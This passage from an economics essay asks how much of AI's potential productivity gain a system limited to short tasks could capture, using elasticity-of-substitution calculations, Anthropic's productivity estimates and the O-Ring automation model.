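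Surveys are a poor way to measure the time spent explaining tasks and checking results, because people may not recognise it as a separate activity. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), more engineers reported spending less time on testing than reported spending more, even though their work had shifted towards directing AI and evaluating its output. The study suggests that they may not think of reading a model's answer as testing. By contrast, one developer quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) spent most of their time testing and reviewing agents' work. None of these studies reports the minutes of explaining and checking per task, by task length, that an estimate would require.

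Even without that figure, the shortest tasks are the least worth handing over individually if part of the time spent explaining and checking is fixed. If explaining a task and checking the result takes ten minutes, handing over a five-minute email loses five minutes, while handing over a two-hour report saves an hour and fifty minutes. Longer tasks surely need more explanation and checking, but the point holds unless that time rises in proportion to the task's length. The problem may also be worse outside software, since programmers already keep much of their context in code and written requests, where an agent can read it.

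Each task takes less time to hand over when many tasks share the same context. A call centre can write its refund policy once and use it for thousands of calls, and each customer's account supplies the rest. The second premise is therefore most plausible for repetitive work like this, and much less plausible for a manager whose twenty emails a day each depend on a different history. The MIT survey doesn't measure this difference, because every example in it came with all the information needed. Its success rates leave out the time a worker would need to write that information down.

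## How the remaining long tasks limit the gain

Even if handing over short tasks took no time or money, the value of automating them would depend on the long tasks left behind. Suppose short tasks account for 80% of the wage bill. A system that could do only those tasks would capture 80% of the value AI could add only if each task were worth its wages whatever happened to the others. An engineering firm that does its calculations and letters in a tenth of the time can produce ten times as many, but it can't sell ten times as many bridges until its engineers have also done the months of design that keep each bridge consistent.

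Economists call tasks complements when the value of one depends on the others also being done. The stronger this complementarity, the more the unautomated tasks limit the gain from automating the rest.

### When values do add up

Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, gives the total productivity gain from small improvements as the sum of each task's share of costs multiplied by the proportional fall in its cost. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is approximately true in any efficient economy where doubling all inputs doubles output. It doesn't matter how strongly the tasks depend on one another. If tasks that make up 80% of costs become 10% faster, output per worker rises by about 8%, even if the firm can't replace any long task with short ones.

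The approximation breaks down if AI's improvements are much larger than 10%, which they may be. The size of the error depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is roughly the percentage by which people shift from one task to another when the tasks' relative cost changes by 1%. (Earlier sections used σ for the spread of a distribution.) At σ = 0, people use tasks in fixed proportions, just as a bicycle needs two wheels per frame however cheap wheels become. At σ = 0.5, if short tasks become ten times cheaper, people use about 3.2 times as many of them for each long task. At σ = 1, they use ten times as many, so each kind of task keeps its share of spending. Above 1, spending moves towards the tasks that have become cheaper.

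If tasks with a share *s* of costs become *A* times faster, output per worker is multiplied by

$$G = \left[\, s\,A^{\sigma-1} + (1-s) \,\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

This follows from the price equations that Korinek and colleagues use. A unit of short work now costs 1/*A* of what it did, and a unit of long work costs the same as before, so the cost of a unit of output falls to 1/*G* of its previous level. At σ = 1, the formula becomes *A<sup>s</sup>*. The table shows the results when short tasks initially account for 80% of costs and become ten times faster.

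| Elasticity σ | Output per worker | Share of the gain from speeding up every task tenfold | Long tasks' share of hours and pay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 times | 29% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 4.9 times | 43% | 44% |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 59% | 20% |
| 2 | 8.2 times | 80% | 2% |

The simple 80% answer is correct only in the last row, where people readily replace long tasks with short ones. In the first row, a product that used to take eight hours of short tasks and two of long ones now takes 2.8 hours, so output per worker rises to about 3.6 times its old level. Making the short tasks still faster can remove only their remaining 0.8 hours, so output per worker can never rise more than fivefold. The limit is 25-fold at σ = 0.5, and there is no limit at σ = 1 or more.

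The starting share matters at least as much as the elasticity. Short tasks may take up only about a fifth of working hours even where they make up 80% of the tasks listed. If *s* is 20%, a tenfold speed-up raises output per worker by only 22% at σ = 0 and 34% at σ = 0.5.

The formula also assumes that workers can move freely from short tasks to long ones, but a call-centre agent whose calls are now handled by an AI system can't quickly become a bridge designer. If nobody could move, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be 3.6 times instead of 4.9. At σ = 0 there would be no gain in output, because the same engineers would still be designing the same number of bridges. The firm could produce that output with fewer people, but the people it let go would add nothing to output unless they found other work.

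### A share that changes with the technology

When tasks are complements, automating the short ones raises the long ones' share of hours and pay. In the table, at σ = 0.5, the long tasks' share rises from 20% to 44%. If short tasks became a hundred times faster, it would reach 71%. The share of economic value that requires long-horizon work therefore changes as short tasks are automated, so a better survey could not settle it permanently. The reachable share weights tasks by today's hours or pay, which already reflect earlier tools, such as spreadsheets, that sped up many short calculations.

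Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, describe how this could happen within a job. In their model, a worker has to perform every task in an occupation. When a machine takes over one task, the time spent on each of the others rises in proportion. If a manager spends 80% of the week on short tasks, 15% on a long project and 5% on supervision, and AI takes over the short tasks, the project would fill 75% of the week and supervision 25%. Few jobs would disappear along with one kind of task. Freund and Mann sorted O\*NET's tasks into 38 categories and had a language model estimate how workers divide their time. One category took more than half of that time in only 2% of occupations.

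AI can also shift pay. In the most extreme of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and wages end up 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and 34% higher in all others than they would have been without AI. The scenario separates office and professional work from other work, rather than short tasks from long ones. But if long tasks were the ones AI couldn't do, the people who could do them would benefit from the same scarcity.

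The loss from a fixed limit on task length can therefore grow as AI gets faster. At σ = 0.5, an economy in which AI speeds up only the short tasks tenfold produces about half as much as one in which it speeds up all tasks tenfold. If the speed-up is a hundredfold, the first economy produces 13% as much as the second. At σ = 2, it would produce about 80% as much with either speed-up.

### How far tasks can replace one another

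Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5. They trace that value to an estimate of substitution between three broad groups of occupations, and acknowledge that other estimates range from below one to above one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3. Their main evidence is studies of how easily businesses replace labour with capital, most of which find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these elasticities as upper limits on σ, because businesses can also respond to a change in costs by moving whole tasks from people to machines. With σ at 0.3, the gain in the example would be 4.3 times.

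They also point to computers, whose share of US business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. We would expect this if people can't easily replace other work with computing. However, the share had risen from about 3.7% in the late 1990s, when computers were also becoming cheaper, so falling prices alone can't explain both movements. Perhaps businesses were finding new uses for computers faster in the 1990s than later.

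None of this evidence measures substitution between short and long tasks. Substitution may be low within a project, because extra calculations can't replace a consistent design, but much higher across the economy, where people can buy fewer products that need long projects and more that don't. An elasticity of around 0.5 seems a reasonable working assumption, but the evidence is too indirect to rule out a value above one.

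Jones and Tonetti's other historical finding is more relevant to a permanent limit. They calculated that US businesses would have lost about 87% of their productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. Most of the benefit came from extending machines to more tasks, because the tasks that people still did soon limited the gains from improving machines on the same tasks.

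A fixed limit on task length resembles that freeze but is less strict, since AI could still take over new short tasks. The figure is also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti measured which tasks businesses automated each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic. Still, the general pattern fits a point Jones makes about computers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

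### Anthropic's productivity estimates

Anthropic has applied the same reasoning to actual AI use. Its first estimate, in 2025, was that widespread use of its existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade. The calculation started from the time Claude seemed to save on tasks in people's conversations with it, which was roughly 80%. Anthropic weighted these savings by each task's share of an occupation's time and the occupation's share of the wage bill, then added them up using Hulten's theorem. It assumed no improvement on tasks that didn't appear in the conversations.

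Over ten years, an extra 1.8 percentage points of growth a year would raise output per worker by about 20%. A fivefold speed-up on about 11% of the wage bill would have roughly the same effect, so the estimate implies a far smaller change than the 80% example.

In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the estimate with a million chat conversations and a million records from its API, and again got 1.8 points from each. It then multiplied the time savings by Claude's success rates, which fall on longer tasks. This lowered the estimate to 1.2 points for chat and 1.0 for the API.

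Anthropic also tested what would happen if the tasks within each occupation were complements. With an elasticity of substitution of σ = 0.5, the estimate was 0.7 to 0.9 points before allowing for failures, and 0.8 for chat and 0.6 for the API after. At σ = 1.5, where workers can shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, the estimate was 2.2 to 2.6 points before allowing for failures. The assumed elasticity therefore changed the result about threefold, using the same conversations and time savings.

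Accounting for AI failures reduced the estimate by a third or more when Anthropic added up the gains, but by much less when it treated tasks as complements. This is probably because speeding up one task helps little if the worker still has to wait for a slower one, so losing some of that speed matters little too. If so, making AI more reliable at tasks it already does would help less than extending it to tasks where it doesn't help yet.

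The 1.8 figure is less certain than its repetition suggests, because it depends on how common a task must be to count. Many rare tasks appear in a million conversations, so Anthropic had to set a threshold. It chose 200 conversations because this reproduced the earlier result. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given roughly 5 points a year.

The exercise also doesn't isolate long tasks. It treats any task that people seldom bring to Claude, such as spending time with pupils or handling laboratory equipment, as a limit on productivity. Anthropic allowed for complementarity only within occupations. If several lawyers draft contracts faster but all need approval from the same busy client, the calculation still counts the full gain for each lawyer. The effect of complementarity could therefore be larger than these estimates suggest.

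### Putting freed time into the remaining tasks

The analysis so far assumes that a long task takes a fixed amount of time, but people can also use extra time to do it better. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) build their model in *O-Ring Automation* on this possibility. The name comes from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The economist Michael Kremer used the seal as an example of production in which one bad part can ruin the whole.

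In the model, the value of a worker's output is the *product* of the quality of each task. The quality of a task done by hand is proportional to the time spent on it. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* works through the case of *n* tasks among which a worker divides the week equally. If machines take over *k* of them, the worker divides the same week among the remaining *n* − *k*. With *q* for the quality the worker used to achieve on each task, and θ for the machine's quality, output is multiplied by

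$$\left(\frac{\theta}{q}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{n}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

The second factor is what Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. Suppose a worker spends eight hours a week on each of five tasks. Four consist of short pieces of work, and the fifth is a long project. If AI does the four as well as the worker did, the worker can spend 40 hours on the project instead of eight, and output rises fivefold. If the AI's work were 70% as good as the worker's, output would still rise slightly. If it were half as good, output would fall by more than two thirds, because the losses in quality on the four tasks compound.

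In the model, an employer also can't judge each task separately. With AI that matches the worker's original quality, automating one of the five tasks multiplies output by 2.4, two by 4.6 and three by 6.3, but automating a fourth lowers the multiple to 5. With three automated, the worker can give 20 hours to each of the last two tasks, and AI that only matches eight hours of human work is no longer good enough to take over either one. A firm might therefore keep a person on a task that AI could do acceptably. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of AI exposure that add up tasks will overstate how many workers AI displaces, and that pay can rise when automation is partial.

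This is encouraging for short-task systems, since people could do the long tasks better than before. But the size of the effect depends on whether quality rises in proportion to time. An engineer with five times as long to design a bridge won't usually produce a bridge five times as valuable. If quality rose with the square root of time, the fivefold gain in the example would shrink to 2.2 times. A proportional rise is more plausible for work that people now rush, such as a teacher's preparation for individual pupils, than for work that already gets enough attention.

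Higher productivity also doesn't guarantee that people will keep working in the same occupation. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. A lawyer freed from reviewing documents could spend more time on strategy, and a better and cheaper service might attract more clients. If it didn't, firms would need fewer lawyers. Those who remained would spend most of their time on long tasks, but long tasks might not take up a larger share of working time across the economy.

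### Redesigning products and jobs

All these limits are weaker if firms can change what they make and how they make it. An engineering firm that gets short design tasks almost for free might stop designing each bridge from scratch and instead offer a catalogue of standard bridges, spending a few days fitting one to each site. It would then do most of the long design work once per standard model rather than once per bridge. Some customers would still need a custom bridge, but many might accept a standard one at a tenth of the price.

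In the formula, this means a higher elasticity. Suppose σ is 0.5 at first and rises to 1.5 as firms redesign their products. In the original example, the gain in output per worker then rises from 4.9 times to 7.5 times. The long tasks' share of hours and pay, which had gone up from 20% to 44%, falls to 7%. A measurement made a few years after AI arrived could therefore greatly overstate how much long-horizon work the economy needs once firms have adapted.

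Employers can redesign jobs too. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and advises other doctors. If AI takes over reading the images, the hospital could combine the advising with checking the AI system, or give the two tasks to different specialists. He warns that studies that hold job boundaries fixed will miss much of what happens to workers. In an early draft of their work on chained tasks, Demirer, Horton and colleagues expected reorganising production to eventually matter more than automating existing tasks.

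*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) adds that developers have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding production back. Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that new ideas improve all tasks, and its parameters come from decades when AI played little part. If long tasks became the main obstacle, companies would invest heavily in AI that could do them.

This is a good objection to treating AI's present limits as permanent, but it is weaker against a legal limit on task length, which would forbid the most direct solution. A strict enough limit would also rule out many of the chains of steps that Demirer and colleagues found worth handing to AI together. Firms would have to adapt in other ways, such as with standard products or with tools that help people do long tasks without taking them over.

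Such tools could make up some of the loss. If AI also made people twice as fast at long tasks, by searching old drawings or checking one section of a plan at a time, the gain in the example would rise from 3.6 to 5.6 times at σ = 0, and from 4.9 to 6.4 times at σ = 0.5. Redesign would probably take longer, because firms have to develop new products, customers have to accept them, and regulators have to approve them in fields such as medicine and construction.
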